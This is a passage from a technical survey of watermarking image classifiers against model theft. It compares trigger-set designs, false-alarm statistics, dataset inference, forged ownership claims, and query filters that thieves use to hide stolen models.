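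To find such photographs, the owner first trains an ordinary network and, for each training photograph, subtracts the true class's score from that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The 100 photographs with the largest differences become the triggers, and each one's highest-scoring wrong class becomes its target answer. During the final training, an extra term in the loss pulls each trigger's internal representation towards the average for its target class. Training is faster than with the margin method because it doesn't require a search for damaging changes to the pictures.

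Surrogates kept 74% of these target answers with soft labels and 56% with hard labels, in the same experiment where the margin method managed 46% and 10%. The choice of photographs and labels made an enormous difference:

| Photographs | Target answers | Trigger accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Trigger accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardest to classify | most likely wrong label | 74% | 77% |
| random | most likely wrong label | 12% | 56% |
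| easiest to classify | most likely wrong label | 1% | 9% |
| hardest to classify | random wrong label | 32% | 15% |
| hardest to classify | least likely wrong label | 2% | 9% |

These results do not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because Li and colleagues trained every network in the table with their own method. But they show that the owner can use any trigger set only because of the wide margin. Without it, the owner must find triggers that the network was already close to getting wrong, and there are few of these. Surrogates gave the target answers to 75 of the best 100 photographs, but only 88 of the best 200.

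Choosing such triggers also weakens the evidence that each match provides. Li and colleagues compared every surrogate with an unmarked network and calculated the probability that a difference of that size would occur by chance. This probability was about 10⁻¹¹ for their own method, with 74% trigger accuracy, and 10⁻¹⁴ for the margin method, with 46%. The margin method gave stronger evidence from fewer matches, probably because the unmarked network also matched many of the multi-view triggers.

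### Building triggers from the task itself

In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) reject unaltered photographs as triggers. They argue that a source model that mislabels ordinary photographs will also mislabel similar ones that honest customers send. They and several other groups instead alter or combine pictures so that customers are unlikely to send anything like the triggers, and then tie the response to the ordinary task in some other way.

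Jia and colleagues had already proposed the first such method, which they call entanglement. The owner stamps a mark on pictures from one class and trains the network to assign them to another. Ordinary training would place the stamped pictures in a separate cluster of internal representations. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues use a quantity called the soft nearest neighbour loss. For each picture i, it compares the closeness of pictures in the same group with the closeness of all the other pictures:

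SNNL = −average over i of log [ Σ exp(−d²/T) over the same group ÷ Σ exp(−d²/T) over all others ]

Here d is the distance between two internal representations, and T controls how much distant pictures count. The two groups are the stamped pictures and the ordinary pictures of the target class. If each group forms its own tight cluster, nearly all of a picture's close neighbours belong to its own group, so the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If the groups are mixed, the loss is higher. The owner subtracts a multiple of this loss from the ordinary loss, so that training mixes the groups at several layers of the network.

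This made a large difference on simple tasks. On handwritten digits, surrogates kept 66% of the target answers, compared with 0.3% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 they kept 19%, compared with 8%, and even the source model gave only 26%. Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker CIFAR-10 result partly to residual networks, whose layers pass their input along unchanged next to the processed version, so the mark on a stamped picture remains visible deep into the network and is hard to mix with anything else. Later results for the same method on CIFAR-10 varied widely. With soft labels, surrogates kept 51% of the target answers in Kim and colleagues' experiments, 15% in Mei and colleagues' and 13% in Yang and colleagues'.

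MEA-Defender joins parts of two photographs from different classes, such as a car and an airplane, and gives the combination a third label, such as "bird". One loss term trains the network to give this target label. Another, the combination loss, keeps the network's output for the trigger close to its outputs for cars and for airplanes. The two terms conflict, so an algorithm adjusts their weights during training. In the trained network, the triggers lie in the same region as real birds, at similar distances from the cars and the airplanes. A thief who trains a surrogate by querying the network with birds therefore also copies the region that contains the triggers. Surrogates kept 76% of the target labels with the combination loss, compared with 27% without it.

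A network trained this way may start to classify every mixture of a car and an airplane as a bird, which could reveal the watermark. Lv and colleagues therefore also train it on cars and airplanes joined in other ways, each labeled "car" or "airplane". This reduced the share of such mixtures that the source model classified as birds from 52% to 5%.

Across three extraction attacks on CIFAR-10, surrogates kept between 84% and 98% of the target answers. The method depends on the thief seeing soft labels, as Lv and colleagues assume. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test, surrogates kept 92% of the target answers with soft labels and 36% with hard ones, and on CIFAR-100 they kept none. Mei and colleagues ran the published code and got lower figures than those originally reported. They also criticize the original results for varying under identical conditions, but the two figures they cite,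 84% and 71%, come from different network architectures.

In DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues' design, each trigger is a square made of four shrunken photographs, each from a different class. To choose the four classes, the owner uses an ordinary network to group all the classes by similarity and takes a representative class from each of four groups, so that the triggers cover as much of the task as possible. Each trigger's target answer is the label to which an unmarked network assigns the lowest probability. During training, an additional loss pulls together the network's representations of pictures with the same label and pushes apart those of pictures with different labels.

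The owner then tests the triggers. Yang and colleagues make a practice surrogate and keep a trigger only if both the source model and the practice surrogate give the target answer and an unmarked network does not. From those, they select the 2,000 triggers for which the practice surrogate has the highest confidence in the target answer.

On CIFAR-10, surrogates kept 99% of the target answers with soft labels and 75% with hard labels, and the source model was as accurate as an unmarked one. Most of the improvement over the margin method seems to come from the pictures themselves. Surrogates kept 82% with no additional loss and no selection. The additional loss raised this to 95%, and selection raised it to 99%. Retention also depended on architecture. In a separate test where the thief queried with CIFAR-10 photographs, surrogates with the source model's architecture kept 83%, while those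 with the much deeper DenseNet161 kept 42%.

### Rehearsing the theft

T2S, short for "Tuning to Survive", measures during training how well a watermark survives, whereas the designs above rely on predictions of what will make it survive. Mei and colleagues start with a source model that has an ordinary watermark and a practice surrogate that has none, then alternate between two steps. They first train the surrogate on the source model's outputs for a batch of ordinary photographs, as a thief would. They then measure the surrogate's error on the triggers and adjust the source model to reduce it.

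The second step is unusual because it changes the source model to improve the practice surrogate. The surrogate's weights depend on the answers it has just learned from, which depend on the source model's weights. The method can therefore calculate how a small change to the source model would have altered what the surrogate learned about the triggers. It then makes the changes that help, while a separate term in the loss protects accuracy on the ordinary task.

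With soft labels, surrogates kept 99.9% of the target answers on CIFAR-10, and with hard labels 97.6%. The source model's accuracy fell by only half a point, from 90.1% to 89.5%. On CIFAR-100 the surrogates kept 95% and 69%. Mei and colleagues did not test the margin method, but they did test three very different kinds of trigger:

| Trigger set on CIFAR-10 | Trigger accuracy of surrogates without rehearsal | With rehearsal |
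|---|---|---|
| out-of-distribution pictures | 52% | 94% |
| two photographs combined | 31% | 99.7% |
| photographs with a specially computed pattern added | 4% | 99.9% |

This supports "any" better than the margin experiments do. The kind of picture hardly affected whether the watermark survived, and even out-of-distribution triggers did well. So a trigger doesn't have to be an ordinary input to survive extraction if the owner trains for survival directly. However, each of the three sets has a single target answer, which a surrogate can learn as a general rule. Mei and colleagues did not try unaltered photographs with random wrong labels, where every trigger is a separate exception.

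The pair of classes also had some effect on survival. When the owner added the pattern to trucks and labeled them frogs, nearly every trigger survived. When the triggers were cats labeled as dogs, 78% survived, the lowest figure for any pair. In another test, a smaller network trained on both the source model's answers and the true labels kept 74% of the target answers on average, though this varied widely between runs. Rehearsal also needs a lot of memory, which may make it hard to use on larger models.

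### Watermarked models are easier to fool

A watermark can affect a model in ways that accuracy on ordinary test photographs does not measure. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues studied evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples to fool a model. They suspected that watermarks make these attacks easier. A network that has learned to give wrong answers to certain pictures contains shortcuts to those answers, and an attacker may find one without knowing the triggers.

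They trained networks on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and tried two attacks. The first looks for one fixed pattern of at most 200 pixels that causes errors on as many pictures as possible. The second changes up to 50 pixels, chosen separately for each picture.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Success of the fixed pattern | Success of the tailored changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98% | 2% | 32% |
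| Entanglement | 96% | 83% | 85% |
| MEA-Defender | 88% | 67% | 80% |
| Margin method | 90% | 12% | 39% |

Stamped and combined triggers made the networks far easier to fool. These designs teach the network a general rule about a visible feature, so an attacker needs only something close enough to that feature. The margin method did much less harm, as expected when each trigger has its own random label, but attacks still succeeded more often than on an unmarked network. Some of this increase may be because the network was a worse classifier, since it also made more errors on unaltered pictures.

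Zhu and colleagues argue that random wrong labels also create shortcuts. To find one, they propose searching for a single pattern that, when subtracted from the mislabelled photographs, makes the network classify them correctly. Adding the same pattern to other photographs should then cause errors. An attacker would need the triggers for this search, but not for the two attacks in the table.

They also show that high trigger accuracy on surrogates can mislead. They took unaltered photographs from one CIFAR-100 class, labelled them all as another class, and trained on them very often. Surrogates kept the watermark almost perfectly, and overall accuracy fell by only about 1%. In the extreme case, the source model had learned to mislabel the entire class. One class in a hundred barely affects the average, so an owner who checks only overall accuracy could miss the damage. Accuracy for each class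 would be a better check. The margin method's wide regions raise the same concern on a smaller scale.

Zhu and colleagues propose using triggers with correct labels instead of wrong ones. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, to make pictures that clearly show one class but that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. The owner then trains the source model to classify them correctly. The resulting model was 98% accurate on unaltered pictures. The fixed pattern fooled it no more often than it fooled an unmarked model, and the tailored changes succeeded only 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the unmarked one. The method works on the same principle as Guo and colleagues' Domain Watermark and has the same weakness against rivals with better classifiers.

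## How often an innocent model passes the test

A surrogate that matches 75 of 100 triggers is strong evidence of theft only if innocent models match far fewer. An owner can try the triggers on a few independent models, but not on every model someone might later put online. But if the owner picked the target labels at random, they can easily calculate the probability of a false alarm for any independent model, including one that does not exist yet.

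### What random labels guarantee

Suppose the task has k classes, and the owner draws a label for each trigger separately, with all k labels equally likely. An independent model gives some answer to the first trigger, say "frog". The owner had a 1 in k chance of drawing "frog", so the model matches with probability 1/k. If its answer were "ship", the probability would be the same. With f(x) for the model's answer to trigger x, y′ for the target label, and sums over all the classes c:

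P(f(x) = y′) = Σ P(f(x) = c) × P(y′ = c) = (1/k) × Σ P(f(x) = c) = 1/k

The first step requires the draw to be independent of the model's answer, and the second requires every label to be equally likely. Neither depends on how accurate the model is or on whether the picture is abstract art or an ordinary photograph of a frog.

The matches are also independent of one another, even if the model's answers are not. A model that answers "frog" to everything still has a separate 1 in k chance on each trigger, because the owner made a separate draw. The number of matches among N triggers therefore follows the binomial distribution:

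P(at least t matches) = Σ (from j = t to N) C(N, j) × (1/k)ʲ × (1 − 1/k)ᴺ⁻ʲ

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of N. *DAWN* (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent formula to decide how many triggers an owner needs. With 256 classes and 70 triggers, a judge can let a copy miss 80% of the triggers and still keep the probability of a chance match below 2⁻⁶⁴, about 1 in 18 billion billion.

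If the labels are random, the owner does not need Adi and colleagues' assumption that a network answers a meaningless picture at random, so using strange pictures does not strengthen this guarantee.

### A hundred triggers and ten classes

An innocent model often passes the test if the threshold equals the rate at which it matches triggers by chance. Suppose the task has ten classes, an innocent model matches 1 in 10 triggers on average, and the owner accuses any model that matches at least 10 of 100. The innocent model then passes 55% of the time.

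Ordinary photographs work much better as triggers if the owner picks each label at random from the nine wrong ones. A 93%-accurate model then matches the assigned label on only one in nine of its mistakes, which is 0.07 ÷ 9, or about 0.78%, of the photographs.

| Matches required out of 100 | Innocent model passes, 10% match rate | Innocent model passes, 0.78% match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 0.1% |
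| 10 | 55% | 1 in 130 million |
| 20 | 0.2% | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| 30 | 1 in 40 million | practically never |

At a 10% match rate, an owner who tests a thousand innocent services would falsely accuse about two of them, even with a threshold of 20 matches. If the queries are ordinary photographs with wrong labels, the owner can set the threshold at ten matches, which is low enough to catch copies that have lost most of the watermark.

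### How an owner can lose the guarantee

Some early designs gave every trigger the same target label. If the owner draws that label at random, each trigger still has a 1 in k chance of a match, but the matches aren't independent because there was only one draw. Suppose an unmarked ten-class network answers "airplane" to every photograph with a certain stamp. If the owner drew "airplane", the network matches every trigger, so the false-alarm probability is 10% whether the owner has a hundred triggers or ten thousand. If the owner chose the label by hand, there is no guaranteed limit on the false-alarm probability.

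An innocent model matches more often when each photograph is assigned its most likely wrong label, as Kim and colleagues did in one test. In the worst case, every mistake by a 93%-accurate model matches the target label. The model then has a 7% match rate and about a 16% chance of reaching ten matches, compared with 1 in 130 million when the wrong labels are chosen at random.

The owner can also spoil a random draw by filtering the triggers afterward. An early public commitment stops a claimant from keeping only the triggers that a suspect model matches. But an honest owner can still cause a milder version of the problem by keeping the triggers that practice surrogates learned best, since some labels may be easy to learn because they fit the image. Yang and colleagues guard against this by also discarding any trigger that an unmarked network matches.

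### Mistakes that models share

The binomial calculation averages over all the labels the owner could have drawn. But the owner draws them once and tests every suspect with the same trigger set, and networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Some cats look like dogs, and some photographs are mislabeled in the original collection. If the collection lists a picture of a truck as "automobile", the owner has a 1 in 9 chance of drawing "truck" as the supposedly wrong label, and every good classifier will then give that label.

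False alarms therefore come in clusters. A trigger set that happens to flag one innocent model is likely to flag others, so testing a hundred similar networks does not amount to a hundred independent checks. But testing even a few independent models can reveal a bad trigger set before the owner commits to it.

Hard photographs make shared mistakes more common. If a model misclassifies m of the triggers, its number of matches follows a binomial distribution with m trials and a 1 in 9 chance on each. With seven mistakes it cannot reach ten matches. With 20 mistakes it reaches ten about once in 54,000 draws, and with 50 mistakes about once in 22. Li and colleagues' design picks the hardest photographs and gives them their most likely wrong labels. This raises both the number of mistakes and the chance that each one matches, so an owner who uses the design has to measure the false-alarm rate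 directly.

### What unmarked models do in practice

Kim and colleagues found no matches in 100 on unmarked networks, which fits the calculation. This does not show that the true rate is zero, because a model with a match rate of 0.78% would match none out of 100 about 46% of the time.

Yang and colleagues compared unmarked networks across many kinds of trigger. One of their tasks, Fashion-MNIST, consists of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Chance alone would give a match rate of 10% on the first two tasks below and 1% on CIFAR-100.

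| Triggers | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 12.6% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Unrelated pictures with one shared label | 1.1% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| Stamped text | 7.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Margin method | 4.0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepTracer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Innocent models scored fairly close to chance on abstract images. On unrelated pictures with a shared label, their scores ranged from 1.1% to 18.6% across two tasks with the same number of classes. Such variation is expected when a single draw decides the result for all the triggers.

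The 10.2% for the margin method is surprisingly high. The unmarked network in that test was 82% accurate, so it should have matched random wrong labels about 2% of the time. Yang and colleagues may have drawn the labels from all ten classes, so that about a tenth of the "wrong" labels were correct. The guarantee would then give a match rate of exactly 1 in 10. Hu and colleagues measured a similar 9.2% for an unmarked network on their rotated photographs. If this explanation is right, excluding the true label is what makes ordinary photographs safer than abstract ones.

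DeepTracer's rates of zero also need some caution, because the network that the owner used to filter the triggers will always give a rate of zero. The filter made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the rate before filtering was only 0.07%, but models that weren't used for filtering provide a better test.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried the CIFAR-10 triggers on unmarked networks with different training. A network trained on similar photographs from another collection had a match rate of 0.9%. They also tested networks trained with two common techniques for combining pictures. The match rate was 0.3% with MixUp, which averages two photographs. It was 4.5% with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so produces pictures more like DeepTracer's squares of four shrunken photographs.

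The highest rates came from networks carrying somebody else's watermark. Those with similar watermarks made from combined photographs matched between 3.3% and 7.6% of the triggers. All these rates are well below the 20% that Yang and colleagues require for an accusation, and the team found no false alarms when they repeated the training with different random seeds. But if such watermarks become common, many innocent models will carry one, and an owner should include those models when setting a threshold.

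### Setting the threshold

When the labels are not random, the owner can replace 1/k in the binomial formula with a match rate measured on independent models. Guo and Potkonjak do this in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, assuming that matches on different triggers are independent. They show that if a model must match at least 15 of 20 triggers, halving the match rate makes a false alarm more than 25,000 times less likely, because each term in the formula raises the rate to at least the fifteenth power.

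Changing where a stamp goes on the photograph reduced the match rate for unmarked networks. A prominent stamp is harder for a thief to remove, but it can hide the object and cause unmarked networks to make mistakes. A search therefore looked for positions where an ordinary network still gave the original label. It moved the pixels of a coloured pattern towards the edges of the picture and cut the match rate by up to a factor of ten. The search used one network, but the rate also fell for other architectures, including five newly trained networks that matched about 1.15% of the triggers.

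Another approach is to choose the threshold from the match rates of known models. Liu and colleagues describe three versions, in which a judge trains both independent models and copies:

- The independent threshold is the highest match rate among the independent models.
- The extracted threshold is the lowest match rate among the copies.
- The mixed threshold is the average for the two groups.

The independent threshold catches most copies but gives innocent models little protection. If a judge sets it using ten independent models, an eleventh model of the same kind has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest. Even if a test raises no false alarms on 20 models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The extracted threshold protects innocent models better, but a thief can escape it by weakening the watermark slightly more than the judge did. Liu and colleagues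 consider the mixed threshold the most sensible.

| Design, on CIFAR-10 | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 10% | 29% | 48% |
| Entanglement | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64% |
| DAWN | 1% | 38.5% | 76% |
| Adversarial examples of Lukas and colleagues | 28% | 57.5% | 87% |

They made their copies by fine-tuning the source model on its own answers, which keeps the copies very close to the original. A surrogate trained from scratch usually keeps less of the original's behavior. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a surrogate trained on hard labels matched 25% of abstract-image triggers, which would fall below the 29% threshold.

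An owner can identify copies with weaker watermarks by using more triggers. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a copy responds to 10% of triggers, a test needs 7,730 queries to limit false alarms to 1 in 10,000 and missed copies to 1 in 100. Its formula treats a difference of 0.1 in the match rate as a tenth of a standard deviation, which is very cautious when innocent models almost never match. If the innocent match rate is 0.78% and matches are independent, the binomial formula meets the same limits with about 170 triggers and a threshold of eight matches.

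### Putting the watermark in the service's answers

DAWN, a system by Szyller and colleagues, alters a few of the answers sent to customers without changing the source model. A thief who trains a surrogate on those answers also trains the watermark into it. The triggers are the thief's own queries, so they are as ordinary as the rest of the thief's training data.

For each query, the system computes a 256-bit string from the picture and a secret key. The string looks random to anyone without the key. Its first half determines whether the system alters the answer, which happens for fewer than 0.5% of queries. The second half determines how the system shuffles the classes the model rated most likely. The same picture always gets the same answer, so a thief learns nothing by repeating a query. To stop a thief from comparing slightly different versions of a picture, the system can compute the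 string from a simplified internal representation that small changes to the picture don't affect.

The owner records the altered answers for each customer, so a match can also identify the customer whose queries produced the surrogate. Honest customers receive wrong answers at the same rate, which lowered the service's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.5%. Surrogates with enough capacity usually memorised nearly all the altered answers. But in later tests on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that a thief could reduce trigger accuracy to 6.5% by averaging the service's answers over several altered versions of each picture.

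Szyller and colleagues assume for simplicity that an innocent model matches each altered answer with probability 1/k. This is approximate because the shuffle favours likely classes, and therefore likely mistakes. But an innocent model usually gives the correct answer, so it rarely matches an altered one. The highest match rate that Liu and colleagues found among independent models was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet. With ten classes the formula gives 10%, so it overstates the risk on both datasets.

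### Using the training data as evidence

Planted answers reduce accuracy, so some researchers have tried to identify copies without them. Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, uses the owner's training data as the secret queries. A network usually has wider margins on pictures it trained on than on new ones. The owner measures the source model's margins on some training pictures and some public ones, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In a dispute, the judge measures the suspect's margins on both groups and uses a statistical test to compare the classifier's scores for them. A large difference suggests that the suspect learned from the owner's data, directly or through the source model's answers.

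In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the evidence was fairly weak even on real copies. Chance would produce the difference they found for surrogates about once in 100 tests, compared with about once in 100 million for the margin method.

A more basic problem is that the method can flag independent models trained on different data of the same kind, as *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller et al., 2022) shows mathematically and by experiment. For example, a network trained on other photographs of cats and trucks can also have wide margins on the owner's photographs. The paper concludes that the method suits only owners whose data is unlike anyone else's, and that preventing these false alarms in other settings "may not be possible".

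Liu and colleagues found that some independent models scored higher than some copies. On CIFAR-10, the highest score for an independent model was 90%, while the lowest for a copy was 73%. On their ImageNet task, the figures were 77% and 63%. When scores overlap like this, any threshold will either miss some copies or accuse some innocent models.

A thief can also make the stolen model harder to detect by training it to resist adversarial examples, though this lowers its accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. The owner has to show training records to others, which may be unacceptable for medical data. Random wrong labels avoid the problem of similar training data, because a network learns only the true labels from such data.

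### Deliberate false claims

The discussion so far assumes an honest owner. Szyller and colleagues warn that a dishonest accuser with access to two models can look for inputs on which they disagree and present the suspect model's answers on those inputs as a watermark. DAWN is particularly vulnerable because its source model is not supposed to give the target answers, so any disagreement between two independent models looks like an altered answer.

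Registration rules are meant to prevent this. The owner publishes a time-stamped commitment to the model, then one to each customer's trigger set. A claim can succeed only against a model that its maker registered later or never registered. A maker who registered earlier can contest the claim by giving the judge the original model.

Liu and colleagues' attack with adversarial examples works despite time stamps, because the accuser can prepare the pictures before the suspect model exists. To make the pictures work on future models, the accuser trains several models for the same task and alters each picture until all the models give the same wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, an innocent model with a different architecture and different training data matched 94% of these pictures when the accuser accepted any wrong label, and 69% when the scheme fixed the label in advance. Amazon's Rekognition service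 matched about 68%.

The attack takes little computation. Training ten helper models took roughly three hours, and preparing the CIFAR-10 pictures then took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the suspect. A model with 75% accuracy was enough to pass the mixed threshold for every scheme against a suspect with 86% accuracy.

The binomial formula applies only if the labels are random with respect to the pictures. Here the accuser has altered the pictures to fit the labels, so 94 matches out of 100 are not the overwhelming evidence they would be with random labels. Using a secret key to choose the labels, as in DAWN, does not solve the problem. More than 88% of the altered pictures kept the same simplified representation under DAWN, and therefore the same target answer, and the accuser could discard the rest.

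### What a judge can do about false claims

Some schemes train a network to read the watermark, and a dishonest claimant could train that network to find one in an innocent model. Hu and colleagues prevent this kind of forgery by using a fixed rule to read the watermark from a model's output probabilities. The fixed rule does not by itself stop someone from altering the pictures.

Liu and colleagues consider several broader remedies. An accuser could prove cryptographically that they followed the official procedure, but for planted watermarks the proof would not cover how they obtained the pictures. For DAWN, customers could sign their queries so that the owner cannot change them later, but an accuser could still get a customer to submit prepared pictures.

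Developers could also train their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate from 94% to 33% and accuracy from 86% to 83%. But 33% is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for abstract images, so the false claim would succeed under that scheme. The training also takes 3 to 30 times as long, and that burden would fall on innocent developers.

More practically, the judge can train some independent models and reject any trigger set that makes them all look stolen. Adversarial examples that fool unknown future models should fool these too. An accuser who brings many disputes might learn enough about the judge's models to build adversarial triggers that pass the check, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

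The judge could instead choose the triggers, or in principle only their labels, which would restore the guarantee from random labels. The owner would submit 100 photographs before training, and the judge would assign each a random wrong label. An independent ten-class model would then match each trigger with probability at most 1 in 9, however the owner had prepared the photographs. With a threshold of 30 matches, even a model that got every photograph wrong would pass only about once in 4 million draws of the labels. But owners would have to go to the judge before training each model they want to protect, even though most of those models will never be disputed.

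## Whether a thief can recognise the queries

These calculations assume that the service returns the stolen model's answer to each trigger. But the thief runs the service and can put a filter in front of the model. If a query looks like part of an ownership test, the filter blocks it or returns some other answer. The watermark is still in the model, but the owner doesn't detect it. Researchers call this an evasion attack.

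*Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) warns that refusing to answer could make the owner suspicious, and suggests answering at random instead. With ten classes, though, a random answer still matches the target one time in ten, so it would reach a threshold of ten matches in 100 about half the time. *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022) describes a filter that avoids this by returning any label except the stolen model's own answer. A direct copy then matches none of the triggers that the filter catches.

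### What screening costs the thief

Every filter also flags some ordinary queries, and the customers who sent them get bad answers. If a service receives a million ordinary queries and 100 triggers, a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones spoils about 1,000 answers to customers. Even if the filter catches every trigger, ten out of eleven flagged queries come from customers. The thief can't tell these from the triggers but doesn't need to, because the service's accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A filter that flags 5% of ordinary queries would spoil 50,000 answers, and customers might notice.

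The number of triggers the filter has to catch depends on the owner's threshold. If the owner requires 80 matches out of 100, the filter can hide a direct copy by catching 21 triggers. If the owner uses ordinary photographs with random wrong labels and requires ten matches, the filter has to catch 91.

### Detectors for unusual pictures

Hitaj and Mancini built their filter from the stolen model. They removed its last layer, so that it produced a list of picture features instead of a label, and trained a small network on those features to separate camera photographs from abstract images. They generated some of the abstract images with a script and collected the rest online. Training took less than two seconds per pass through the data on an ordinary laptop. In tests with five different ImageNet networks standing in for the stolen model, the filter classified 93 to 96% of pictures correctly.

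This is enough to defeat a test that uses abstract art. But if the errors fell equally on both kinds of picture, the filter would also flag 4 to 7% of customers' photographs. A thief would probably want it to flag fewer photographs, but it would then catch fewer triggers too.

Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, tried to make triggers that such a detector would miss. Their encoder, a small network, combines an ordinary photograph with the owner's logo to produce a nearly identical photograph. A discriminator network learns to tell the altered photographs from the originals, while the encoder learns to make this harder. The classifier learns to give each altered photograph a random target label while still classifying the originals correctly.

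They then trained detectors for a thief who has 10% of the training photographs and can make an equal number of triggers by the same method. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A small detector scored about 0.5 on the redrawn pictures and above 0.94 on earlier designs. A stronger one, built on ResNet-18 layers, scored 0.65 on the redrawn pictures and 0.98 on the earlier designs.

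The redrawn pictures are detectable. The watermarked classifier gives the target answer to more than 90% of them and still classifies ordinary photographs normally, so it must be responding to some difference between the two. A good enough detector could use the same difference. The difference can survive training because the discriminator only forces the encoder to hide the traces that the discriminator can find.

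### Eleven designs against one detector

Lee and colleagues tested this with a detector that needs no examples of triggers. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures usually reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. Lee and colleagues trained one for each class, using half of the test photographs. For each query, the detector works as follows:

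1. Ask the stolen model for its answer.
2. Reconstruct the picture with the autoencoder for that class.
3. Measure the difference between the picture and its reconstruction in three ways.
4. Flag the query if any of the three differences exceeds its threshold.

They set the thresholds so that the detector flagged at most 0.1% of the pictures used to train the autoencoders. They then tested it on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the detector's accuracy for eight of the eleven designs.

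| Triggers | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over photographs | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Stamped text | 98.3% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 99.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Li and Zhang's redrawn pictures | 94.8% | 85.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| Entanglement | 98.6% | 92.2% | 52.5% | 84.5% | 87.8% |
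| Abstract images | 99.5% | 87.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| Unrelated pictures | 98.3% | 97.9% | 49.7% | 39.4% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary pictures with wrong labels | 62.5% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% | 82.0% |

Lee and colleagues count a watermark as broken if the detector is at least 85% accurate, which it was for 38 of the 55 models. The detector reached that accuracy on the redrawn pictures in four of the five tasks, and they conclude that the original test of those triggers was too weak. The only design they call robust uses ordinary training pictures with changed labels, and the detector broke it only on traffic signs.

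On CIFAR-10, the detector did worse on abstract images and unrelated pictures than on ordinary photographs with wrong labels, even though the photographs were less strange. An autoencoder can reconstruct a simple picture well even if its training data contained nothing similar. A detector trained on examples of abstract art, like Hitaj and Mancini's, does not have this weakness, but to train one, the thief has to guess what kind of trigger to expect.

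Some of these figures also imply that the detector would wrongly flag many customers' queries. For Tiny-ImageNet, it was right only 39.4% of the time on unrelated pictures. On a balanced test, such low accuracy is possible only if it flagged at least 21% of the ordinary pictures, far more than the 0.1% Lee and colleagues had aimed for. They had only about 25 photographs to train each Tiny-ImageNet autoencoder, so the autoencoders probably reconstructed new photographs poorly.

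In the last row of the table, the detector scored 78% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, which is surprising because a detector that used only the pictures should have scored about 50%. It probably did better because it also used the stolen model's answer, which let it check whether the picture matched the label. If the model labels a frog "truck", the detector reconstructs the frog with the truck autoencoder, and the reconstruction is poor.

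Li and Zhang's triggers have wrong labels too, so this also changes what the result for their design means. On traffic signs, the detector was as accurate on unaltered pictures as on redrawn ones, so the wrong labels alone could explain its success. On CIFAR-10, it was 11 points more accurate on the redrawn pictures, which suggests that the encoder left traces in them.

A detector score of 78% might not be enough to hide the theft. If the detector flagged almost no ordinary photographs, it caught about 56% of the triggers, so a direct copy would still give about 44 target answers out of 100. That is too few for a threshold of 80 but far more than ten.

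### Combined pictures and exact phrases

Yang and colleagues tested their squares of four shrunken photographs with two standard methods for finding unusual data. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a picture is compared with its nearest neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a picture from the rest.

| Task | Outlier factor: triggers flagged | Ordinary pictures flagged | Isolation forest: triggers flagged | Ordinary pictures flagged |
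|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 37.1% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.1% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Even in the worst case, the source model still gave the target answer to 66% of the triggers after filtering, well above the 20% that Yang and colleagues require. When they repeated the test on surrogates, the outlier factor caught 2% to 16% of triggers. On CIFAR-10, the isolation forest flagged ordinary pictures about 40 times as often as triggers. This may be because a combination of four classes falls near the middle of the data, while an unusual photograph of a single class lies near the edge.

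These methods look for anything unusual and use no knowledge of how the triggers are designed. A thief who knew the design could make similar squares and train a detector on them, or look for straight seams across the middle of a picture. Yang and colleagues considered a thief who knows the design, but that thief used it to fine-tune the surrogate, which reduced trigger accuracy to 27%. They did not test whether the same thief could screen queries.

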